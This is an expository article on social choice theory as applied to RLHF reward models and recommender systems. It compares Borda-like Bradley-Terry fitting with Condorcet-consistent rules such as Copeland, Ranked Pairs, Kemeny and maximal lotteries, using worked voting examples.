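# Condorcet-Consistent Aggregation in Recommender Systems and AI Alignment: What the Axioms Demand and What They Cost

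## What does it mean for a rule to respect the majority?

Preference aggregation means turning many people's preferences into one decision. The people may be citizens electing a president, friends picking a film, or annotators, the workers AI companies pay to compare a chatbot's answers. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes everyone's preferences and produces either one option or a ranking of all the options. The study of such rules is called social choice theory. Much of it goes back to an argument in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda, who wanted to add up points, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought that a candidate able to beat every rival one on one should win. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks that candidate whenever there is one. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply the same standard to the training of language models.

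### When a system has to aggregate

Software needs a rule of this kind when people who disagree must share one output. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives three examples: annotators who disagree about which response is better, a recommender system with millions of users, and an AI assistant that plans a holiday for a whole family. A music service that builds a separate playlist for each listener doesn't need such a rule, because it doesn't have to resolve their disagreements.

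Group recommenders, which suggest one film or restaurant to several people at once, are the plainest case. Researchers have long borrowed strategies for them from social choice theory. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) reports that these strategies are still widely used, either on their own or as baselines for more elaborate methods. The strategies can easily disagree. Suppose one friend rates film A at 10 and film B at 6, while the other rates A at 4 and B at 6. Adding the ratings favours A, by 14 to 12. Protecting the less happy friend favours B, whose lowest rating is 6 against A's 4. The ratings do not determine which strategy to use, so a system that names one film makes that choice itself. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) collected 600 pairs of real users with this kind of conflict from MovieLens, a public database of film ratings, and made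 up 600 more. When Du asked three language models for a joint pick without specifying a rule, they chose a single option in 93 to 98 percent of these cases.

A single person can also have competing interests. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a library of 78 values that social media users can choose from when they customise their feeds. A language model turns each value into a way of ranking posts. If someone picks several values, the resulting rankings have to be combined into one feed.

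The problem is larger in scale for a language model that serves the public, because it learns from many annotators but ends up with a single policy, meaning one probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score r. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response a to response b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language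 model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

If 60 percent of annotators like a blunt answer and 40 percent like a gentle one, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, and every user gets the model trained on those scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting a reward model to real disagreement is therefore a form of aggregation, even though nobody in this pipeline takes a vote. They add that the final training step can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in the model's output.

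The usual defence of reward modelling is the statistical argument that annotators are noisy observers of one underlying truth, which the reward model estimates. This is a fair description of people checking arithmetic, but it fits badly when annotators disagree about what matters, because there may then be no common truth to estimate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, therefore prefer to judge the method by the properties of its output, as social choice theorists judge voting rules.

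### Profiles, margins and scores

The input to an aggregation rule is a preference profile, the collection of all individuals' rankings or pairwise comparisons. For any two options a and b, the majority margin of a over b is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Papers on language models often divide this margin by the number of people, which doesn't change its sign. If the margin is positive, a beats b head to head. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head.

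Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

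Borda's method uses the same head-to-head contests but scores each option by the total number of pairwise votes it wins against all the others. Textbook versions award points by position, with m options earning m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second, and so on down to 0. The two counts agree because a person who ranks an option first prefers it to the m − 1 others, and likewise for lower positions. Dividing an option's score by the number of pairwise votes it could have won gives its average win rate. This is the form that matters for language models because, under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their average win rate.

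A Condorcet winner beats every other option head-to-head, by however small a margin, while a Borda winner receives the most votes in total across all its head-to-head contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate between proponents of the two as unsettled.

### What an axiom is

The choice of rule can change the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three options on which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. To compare rules without checking profiles one at a time, theorists use axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet on every possible profile. A proof that a rule satisfies an axiom covers every profile, while a single counterexample shows that the rule violates it. Neither result shows how often failures occur in practice or whether the axiom is desirable.

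Every voting rule violates at least some common-sense axiom, as *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) points out, but one rule may fail on a large share of profiles and another only on contrived ones. A test that treats the two alike may suit a political election, where one bad outcome is serious, but *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (2021) argues that it is often too coarse for frequent, low-stakes decisions such as those in recommender systems. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) proposes measuring how often a rule breaks an axiom, its "axiom violation rate", and designing rules that keep the rate low.

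Two of the axioms in this field do not involve majorities. Pareto optimality (PO), or unanimity, requires that a rank above b whenever everyone prefers a to b. Every standard voting method satisfies it, so it is a very weak requirement for a training method. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the collective ranking of a and b depend only on how individuals compare a and b, not on what they think of some option c. IIA is far more restrictive than PO, though it sounds nearly as harmless. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, a rule that turns every combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy both PO and IIA only if it follows one person's preferences regardless of everyone else's. Non-dictatorial rules that always produce a ranking and satisfy PO must therefore violate IIA in at least some cases.

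### Three precise versions of a loose phrase

With two options, respecting the majority means choosing the one that more than half the people prefer. With three or more, "supported by more than 50 percent" can be read in several ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Three axioms make the meaning precise.

Majority consistency requires a rule to choose any option that more than half the people rank first. (Maura-Rivero and colleagues write "at least half" in their formal definition, but two options could then qualify in an evenly split group, so the usual condition is more than half.) The axiom applies only when such an option exists, which may seldom happen when there are many options.

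A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Different people can make up the majority against each rival, so the winner need not be the favourite of a majority.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires that if the majority's preferences on every pair of options form a consistent ranking, the rule outputs that entire ranking. Ge and colleagues use this version to judge reward learning, where the scores of all the responses matter, not just the top one.

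A five-person example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows how a familiar rule can fail all three. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The table gives each colour's votes in each contest.

| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

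Blue beats both red and green 3 to 2, so blue is the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of three of the five people. But red has the highest Borda score, so a rule that uses Borda scores picks red, which violates Condorcet consistency and even majority consistency. The rule also violates PMC, because the pairwise majorities form the ranking blue, red, green, while the Borda ranking is red, blue, green. PO holds, since the only unanimous preference is for red over green and the Borda ranking places red above green.

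Red wins only because green is an option, even though nobody ranks green first. All five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green, and those two extra votes outweigh red's one-vote loss to blue. Without green, blue would win, so Borda also violates IIA here. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive and conclude that a language model trained on such preferences should return blue. A defender of Borda could reply that nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. The profile shows that Borda can override a majority. Whether it was wrong to do so here depends on how much weight those two people's dislike of blue deserves, and rankings don't measure how strong a dislike is.

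### How the majority axioms relate

Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. If more than half the people rank an option first, those same people prefer it to each rival, so it wins every pairwise contest and is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always chooses Condorcet winners will choose it.

A majority-consistent rule need not be Condorcet-consistent. The standard counterexample is plurality rule, which elects whoever has the most first places. It is majority-consistent because an option with more than half the first places must have the most. But it fails to elect the Condorcet winner in a 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Candidate A has 8 first places, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none. No one has the 11 needed for a majority, so majority consistency does not require any particular winner. Plurality elects A, whom the other 13 voters all rank last.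 The Condorcet winner is C, who has fewer first places than A or B but beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

PMC's relation to Condorcet consistency is harder to state, and the literature describes it a little loosely. Ge and colleagues call PMC an extension of Condorcet consistency to rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, call Condorcet consistency a weaker version of PMC, which suggests that any rule with PMC is Condorcet-consistent. This is true on profiles where the majority verdicts form a ranking, because the option at the top is the Condorcet winner. But PMC imposes no condition on a profile that contains a cycle, even if the cycle includes only options that lose to a Condorcet winner.

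Nasipuri and colleagues supply the counterexample themselves, in an appendix. Three voters rank four candidates:

- Voter 1: c4, c1, c2, c3
- Voter 2: c4, c2, c3, c1
- Voter 3: c3, c1, c2, c4

Voters 1 and 2 both put c4 first, so c4 beats each of the others 2 to 1. Among the other three, c1 beats c2, c2 beats c3 and c3 beats c1, also by 2 to 1. This cycle involves only the places below c4, but it means PMC does not apply, so a rule may rank c4 last on this profile without violating the axiom. Nasipuri and colleagues' first method for fitting rewards drops every majority constraint when there is a cycle, and on this profile it can return a reward that puts c3 or c1 on top. PMC does not imply majority consistency either, since c4 is the first choice of two of the three voters.

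Condorcet consistency does not imply PMC either, because it constrains only the top place. In the example of the five people and their colours, the ranking blue, green, red has the Condorcet winner on top but puts green above red, although all five people prefer red. Condorcet consistency alone does not exclude this ranking. PO does, and so does PMC, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference and the majority preferences here form a ranking. When the majority preferences contain a cycle, PMC does not protect unanimous preferences, so a designer who wants PO has to ensure it separately.

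### Why Condorcet winners appeal

One argument for choosing the Condorcet winner is that the choice is stable. Suppose a group has settled on an option, and any member may propose a replacement, with a majority vote between the two. A Condorcet winner would survive every such vote, and when one exists, any other option would lose to it. For example, if the five people above were given red, three of them would vote to replace it with blue. The designers of a system that chooses red would have to justify that choice to those three people.

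The other argument is compromise. Foley and Maskin (2025) make it with an imaginary election in which Red has 45 percent of first choices, Blue has 30 percent and Purple has 25 percent. Purple stands between Red and Blue, and supporters of both rank it second. Plurality elects Red. So does a runoff, because Purple is eliminated in the first round and Red then beats Blue. Yet 55 percent of voters prefer Purple to Red, and 70 percent prefer Purple to Blue. Purple is therefore the Condorcet winner, although a different coalition supports it in each contest.

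This example rests on a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. It applies when the options can be arranged on a line and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". The median voter is the one whose favourite has more than half of all favourites at or to its left and more than half at or to its right. Against any option further right, the median voter's favourite gets the votes of everyone whose own favourite is at or to the left of it, which is a majority. The same argument applies to options further left, so a Condorcet winner always exists, and it is the median voter's favourite.

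This idea of compromise is narrower than it may seem. The five-person colour profile is also single-peaked, on a line that runs blue, red, green. Red is the middle option and the only one that nobody ranks last, but three of the five people are at the blue end, so the median voter is too, and blue wins. In Foley and Maskin's election, the median voter's favourite happens to be the middle option, Purple, and Borda's method also elects it. Compromise is therefore a good argument against plurality and runoffs but a weak one for preferring Condorcet to Borda, which differ more clearly in stability.

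Both arguments need a Condorcet winner to exist, and in political elections one nearly always does. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. All but two had a Condorcet winner. In New South Wales, Australia, 154 out of 155 did. Foley and Maskin caution that none of these elections used a Condorcet rule, and that a different rule might have changed how people voted and who ran. Elections also tend to have only a handful of candidates, whom voters can place from left to right. Films and possible answers to a prompt have no such ordering, and the number of possible answers is effectively endless.

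## Which rule do standard reward models and recommenders already apply?

A reward model's training loss is the formula that measures how badly its scores fit the comparisons. This loss already determines a voting rule, so the engineer never has to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. Standard reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss, which applies Borda's rule, so they can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. If engineers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's preference, the same loss applies a Condorcet-consistent rule instead.

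### Why fitted scores follow Borda

Take one prompt and a finite set of responses. Write P(a ≻ b) for the share of people who prefer a to b, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), so that the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance of preferring a to b at σ(r(a) − r(b)). Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss. This is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, shrinks towards zero as the winner's score pulls ahead, and grows without limit as the loser's does. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the total loss is proportional to

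L(r) = − Σ P(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss ranks the responses by Borda score. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each response take any score, whereas a real reward model has to compute its scores from features of the text.

Suppose r(a) rises slightly while the other scores stay fixed. For each rival b, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b), which is the share of votes the model predicts for a minus the share a really gets. At the minimum these differences must cancel out, so

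Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a ≻ b), summing over every b other than a.

The right-hand side is a's Borda score divided by the number of people. Call it B(a).

Adding one half to both sides gives the left-hand side a term for a against itself, because σ(0) = 1/2. The equation becomes F(r(a)) = B(a) + 1/2 for every a, where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

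The argument holds for any mix of opinions, even if people's preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, as long as a minimum with finite scores exists.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The balance equation is appealing in sport because it makes each team's predicted number of wins equal the number it actually won. When every team plays every other equally often, the ratings rank the teams in the same order as a league table based on wins.

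According to Halpern and colleagues, the balance equation appears in work by Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech, all of whom assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this link to RLHF. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", a factor that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. They also add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², which guarantees a finite minimum. The penalty adds λt to F(t), which still rises with t, so the proof still holds.

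They checked the result on artificial data in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value an option at twice the number and the other half value it at zero. The average value therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but at 0.8 the average win rate drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45, because half the people rank options from that point up below everything under 0.8. The fitted scores closely followed the win rate.

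The "voters" in this theorem can be criteria as well as people. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25 percent for one trained on both. This confirms that a single score blends the two standards, though many rules other than Borda would blend them too.

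### The five-person profile, fitted

In the five-person colour profile, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Some people prefer green to blue, some prefer blue to red, and everyone prefers red to green. No colour or group of colours therefore wins every vote against the rest, so a finite fit exists. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the fit, so we can set blue's score to 0. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green.

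| Contest | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82.4% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |

Two balance equations are enough to check these figures. Red's actual shares add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and its fitted shares to 0.576 + 0.824 = 1.400. Blue's actual shares add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and its fitted shares to 0.424 + 0.776 = 1.200. Green's equation then follows because the shares in each contest add up to 1.

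The model gets every total right but reverses the contest between red and blue, predicting that 58 percent of people prefer red when 60 percent prefer blue. The error arises when one score per colour has to account for all three contests. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that with only two options, the gap between scores that minimises the logistic loss is the logarithm of the odds. For red and blue alone, that would put blue ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

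The loss cannot recover the Condorcet winner because the fit depends only on each option's vote total. In another group of five people, two rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, red, green; and one ranks green, red, blue. The Borda scores are again 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so the fitted rewards are identical. But here red is the Condorcet winner, beating blue 3 to 2 and green 4 to 1. Later training that uses only the rewards cannot distinguish the two groups.

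The totals also depend on which responses the annotators see. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as the chance of beating a response drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. If green makes up a share g of those draws, red's score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1. Red therefore comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, even though the five people's opinions stay the same.

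Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, which tends to promote compromises and push down polarising ones. Critics reply that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely put red last, blue's total stays at 6 while red's falls to 4 and green's rises to 5, so blue wins instead of red. Condorcet-consistent rules can also be manipulated. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any non-dictatorial rule that always names one winner, and under which at least three options can win, is open to such manipulation on some profile.

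### What policy optimisation does to the gap

The last step of RLHF weighs the average reward against the penalty for drifting from the base policy, the language model as it was before this step. With no limit on what the model can represent, the best policy has a closed form:

π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)).

Here β measures how strongly training pursues reward, and a larger β corresponds to a weaker penalty. The ratio of red to blue in the output is their ratio in the base policy times exp(0.305β), so the gap in reward acts through an exponent. If the base policy names each colour a third of the time, the results are:

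| β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The votes are the same in every row. At β = 10, the policy almost never gives the answer that three of the five people rank first. A reward model that misorders two responses by a small amount may therefore look nearly right and still produce a language model that gives the wrong response almost every time.

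The base policy also matters. If it outputs blue ten times as often as red, red overtakes blue only once β exceeds about 7.5. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that follows the Borda order, but the most common response after training may still be one that the base model already favoured.

### Recommenders that learn from clicks

Recommender systems use the same loss under another name. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, introduced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for services that have no ratings, only records of what people clicked, watched or bought. For every user u, the method pairs each item i that the user clicked with each item j that the user did not, and assumes that u prefers i to j. It makes no comparison between two clicked items or between two unclicked ones. Training then maximises

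Σ log σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j)) − λ‖Θ‖²,

where x(u, i) is user u's score for item i and the last term penalises large values of the model's parameters Θ. With the sign reversed, this is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty, except that the scores now depend on the user. In the version known as matrix factorisation, each user and each item has a short list of numbers, and x(u, i) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The comparisons are weaker evidence than an annotator's, since a user may have skipped an item out of dislike or simply never noticed it.

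Heymann (2025) points out in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* that a recommender represents each user only by an embedding, a list of numbers, and may not be able to distinguish two people with different tastes. There would be no disagreement to resolve if every user had a free set of scores, but here the system instead aggregates the preferences of everyone with the same embedding. Heymann assumes that each user has definite preferences, so the probability in the formula is the share of users with a given embedding who prefer one item to another. For example, if a service has only a new customer's age and country, the "electorate" is all customers of that age in that country. If comparisons are equally frequent and the scores for each embedding are free, the Borda result applies within each group. A more detailed embedding makes the groups smaller and leaves less disagreement to resolve.

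Click data divides the catalogue into items each user clicked and items they didn't. Within a group of users who share an embedding, item i's majority margin over item j is the number who clicked only i minus the number who clicked only j, which equals i's total clicks minus j's. The most-clicked item is therefore the Condorcet winner, and a cycle is impossible. The fitted scores can still rank items differently from their click totals, because a click from someone who clicks on few items enters more training pairs than a click from someone who clicks on many. Heymann proposes an alternative to Bayesian Personalized Ranking that can handle cyclic preferences, but that advantage depends on richer feedback than clicks, such as the explicit comparisons in Heymann's model.

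### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

An option's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head majority contests it wins, and the Copeland rule ranks options by this score. In the five-person profile, blue scores 2, red 1 and green 0. The rule is Condorcet-consistent because, with m options, a Condorcet winner scores m − 1, while every other option loses to it and so scores at most m − 2. The rule also satisfies PMC, because when the majority verdicts form a ranking, the top option scores m − 1, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0.

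*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the labels is enough to produce this rule. Before fitting, engineers replace all the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. In the loss, P(a ≻ b) becomes 1 if more than half prefer a and 0 if fewer than half do. The right-hand side of the balance equation then counts a's majority wins instead of its votes. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the fitted scores follow the Copeland order. On complete rankings the method also satisfies PO, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every option that b beats.

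Xiao and colleagues' argument has a gap. It starts from scores at which the slope of the loss is zero, but no such scores exist when there is a Condorcet winner, because that option never loses a majority label and the loss keeps falling as its score rises. An and colleagues make the same observation about a single pair with one-sided labels. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use repairs the result, since the loss then reaches its minimum at finite scores and the Copeland order is kept. For the five-person profile with λ = 0.1, the scores are 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green. With λ = 0.01, they are 3.39, 0 and −3.39. Blue now wins, but the engineer's choice of λ determines the size of its lead, and therefore how far policy optimisation will go.

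Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects already reduce votes to majority labels, treating the minority's votes as noise. Often each comparison has only one annotator, and Xiao and colleagues show separately that the ordinary loss then has the same majority guarantees. Collecting several votes on every pair takes many more annotators, which they acknowledge as the main limitation of their proposal.

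Majority labels discard the size of each majority. Suppose 501 people out of 1,000 rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other 499 rank red first, green second and blue third. The labels put blue above red and green, and red above green, just as they would if 999 people held the first ranking and one held the second. If two of the 501 switch to the other ranking, blue falls from first place to last under the labels, but its Borda score drops only from 1,002 to 998.

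Annotation teams must also estimate each majority from a sample. If 51 percent of the public prefer one answer, most of a random panel of five will prefer the other about 48 percent of the time. The resulting label is nearly random, but it counts as much in the loss as a unanimous one.

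## What do Condorcet-consistent rules do when majorities form a cycle?

Condorcet-consistent rules all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there is none and no contest is tied, every option loses to at least one rival, so any choice overrides a majority. The rules differ in which majority they override and in how much data and computing they need.

To compare these rules, suppose nine people rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b.

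| Contest | Votes | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| b over c | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| c over a | 5 to 4 | 1 |

The majorities form a cycle in which each option wins one contest, so the Copeland rule ties all three. The Borda rule ties a and b at 10 points each and gives c 7. Like Copeland, the other rules in this section are Condorcet-consistent, but they also use the sizes of the margins.

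### Overriding the weakest majority

Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Option a loses only to c, by 1, while b loses to a by 3 and c loses to b by 5, so minimax picks a. The rule is simple, but it can pick an option that loses to every other option. If three options form a cycle with margins of 5 and a fourth loses to each of them by 1, minimax picks the fourth because its worst defeat is only 1.

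*The River Voting Method*, by Döring, Brill and Heitzig, describes a test that excludes such winners. An option is "immune" if, for each rival that beats it, a chain of majority victories leads from the option back to that rival, and every victory in the chain is at least as large as the defeat. Every profile has at least one immune option. In the nine-voter profile, a is immune because it loses to c by 1, but beats b by 3, and b beats c by 5. Five people can object that they prefer c to a, but the two majorities that lead from a to c are larger. Option b is not immune, because it loses to a by 3 and its only chain back to a includes c's one-vote win over a. Option c is not immune either, because it loses to b by 5 and its only chain back to b includes the same one-vote win.

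Four rules build on this idea:

- Split Cycle finds every majority cycle, deletes the result with the smallest margin in each, and picks every option that is then undefeated. Here it deletes c over a, which leaves a undefeated.
- Ranked Pairs goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps b over c, then a over b, and skips c over a. The ranking is a, b, c.
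- The Schulze method, or Beat Path, takes the smallest margin in a chain of victories as the chain's strength and compares the strongest chains in each direction. From a to c the strongest chain has strength 3, and from c to a it has strength 1, so a finishes ahead of c. It finishes ahead of b by the same figures.
- River works like Ranked Pairs but also skips any result against an option that has already lost a kept contest. Here it keeps the same two results and picks a.

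River's extra condition changes which results are kept in the five-person colour profile, where blue beats red and green by 3 to 2 and all five people prefer red to green. Ranked Pairs keeps all three results. River keeps red over green, then blue over red, but skips blue over green because it has already kept a loss for green. With m options, Ranked Pairs may keep all m(m − 1)/2 results, while River always keeps m − 1, one for each losing option, so a person can trace by hand why the winner won.

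These rules agree on simple cycles but not on complicated ones. In a six-option example from Döring and colleagues, Ranked Pairs picks c, Schulze picks b and River picks a, while Split Cycle returns all three.

Equal margins are a more practical difficulty. In the cycle formed by Ana, Bob and Carla, every margin is 1. Ranked Pairs and River then skip whichever result comes last in an arbitrary tie-breaking order, so that order decides the winner. Equal margins are rare in a large electorate but common when five annotators judge each pair of chatbot answers, because the winning margin can only be 1, 3 or 5.

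### Kemeny's rule

For each possible ranking, Kemeny's rule counts how many times a voter orders a pair of options the other way, and it chooses the ranking with the lowest count. Three voters disagree with the ranking a, b, c about a and b, two about b and c, and five about a and c, for a total of 10. The other five rankings have totals of 12 (b, c, a), 13 (b, a, c), 14 (c, a, b), 15 (a, c, b) and 17 (c, b, a). Kemeny's rule therefore also puts a first.

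This rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed it lower, moving it to the top would change only its contests with the options it passed. A majority prefers it in each of those contests, so the total would fall.

### The maximal lottery

A rule can also leave the choice partly to chance. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that no option, and no other set of probabilities, beats it in expected majority margin. In symbols, if M(x, y) is the margin of x over y, the probabilities p must satisfy

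Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y, summing over x.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) attributes the rule to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it in 1984. The condition describes a game in which two players each name an option, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's option over the second's. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both face the same table of margins, so neither has an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some random strategy at least breaks even on average against anything the opponent does. That strategy is a maximal lottery. A computer can find it by linear programming, using nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1 and make the worst expected margin as large as possible.

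When a Condorcet winner exists, naming it every time wins the game, so the lottery gives it probability 1. In the nine-voter profile the probabilities are 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. The expected margin against each option is zero:

| Opponent names | Expected margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| a | (1/9 × −3) + (3/9 × 1) = 0 |
| b | (5/9 × 3) + (3/9 × −5) = 0 |
| c | (5/9 × −1) + (1/9 × 5) = 0 |

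This is the only maximal lottery for the profile. Brandl and Brandt note that there is never more than one when the number of voters is odd.

In a three-way cycle, a maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Option c is therefore three times as likely as b, although seven of the nine people prefer b to c. This is because c beats a, the most likely choice, whereas b loses to a by 3. A committee that meets once may find it hard to defend choosing c. A chatbot, by contrast, already draws its answers at random from a distribution, which is one reason researchers have considered training language models towards a maximal lottery.

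The probabilities can also jump when one person changes their vote. If one of the three people who rank b, c, a switches to b, a, c, then a beats c by 5 to 4 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so its probability rises from 5/9 to 1. The rules that already picked a still pick it.

Randomising does make one kind of consistency possible. If two groups of voters separately reach the same outcome, it seems natural that they should also reach it together. The Borda rule guarantees this, but Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule that returns a set of winners can do so. Brandl and Brandt report that, with three options, profiles of at most nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. Kemeny's rule avoids it because the guarantee then applies to whole rankings, and the maximal lottery avoids it because the guarantee applies to probabilities. Brandl and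 Brandt prove that, under some mild conditions, the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that combines this guarantee with a requirement about near-identical options.

### How hard the rules are to compute

Most of these rules are fast once the margins are counted. Copeland and minimax take about m² steps for m options, Schulze takes about m³, and the maximal lottery requires solving one linear program. Ranked Pairs is also fast with a fixed tie-breaking order. Determining which options could win under some tie-breaking order is NP-complete for Ranked Pairs, but Döring and colleagues report that it is tractable for River.

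Kemeny's rule is much harder to compute. Three options have 6 possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of m. That is the worst case, and real profiles are often easier.

One way to exploit this is to settle pairs of options before the search begins. Suppose a ranking of the nine-voter profile has b above a. Moving a to just above b removes three disagreements about that pair and adds only one if a passes c on the way, so no best ranking has b above a. Similarly, b must be above c, because moving c below b removes five disagreements and adds at most one. Together, these results give the ranking a, b, c without any search, even though a majority prefers c to a.

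In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) developed a stronger version of this pruning. They report that a general-purpose solver becomes slow and unpredictable with about 100 options or more. On simulated profiles of that size, one version of their method cut the solver's time by average factors of 200 to 1,000 when voters agreed moderately, but by only 1.5 to 6 when the votes were nearly random. They also ran it on the complete, tie-free rankings in PrefLib, a public archive of real preference data, and solved all but four profiles within 300 seconds each on a laptop.

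Approximate methods can handle larger problems. Phung and Hamel (2026) note in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* that ordering options by Copeland score never produces more than four times the minimum number of disagreements. Minimising a related distance called Spearman's footrule lowers the factor to two but can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Neither bound is a strong guarantee. On the nine-voter profile, all options tie under Copeland, and an unlucky tie-break gives the ranking c, b, a, with 17 disagreements instead of the minimum of 10.

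Their better approximations divide the options into blocks, solve small blocks exactly and join the results. With 50 options, one version found a best ranking in 98 of 100 simulated profiles with 20 voters, but in only 21 of 100 with five voters. Annotation panels are often small, so the five-voter result may be more relevant.

### When most comparisons are missing

Measuring the margins can take more work than applying the rule. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, but a hundred candidate answers make 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs several votes before its majority is reliable. An election avoids this problem because every ballot ranks all the candidates.

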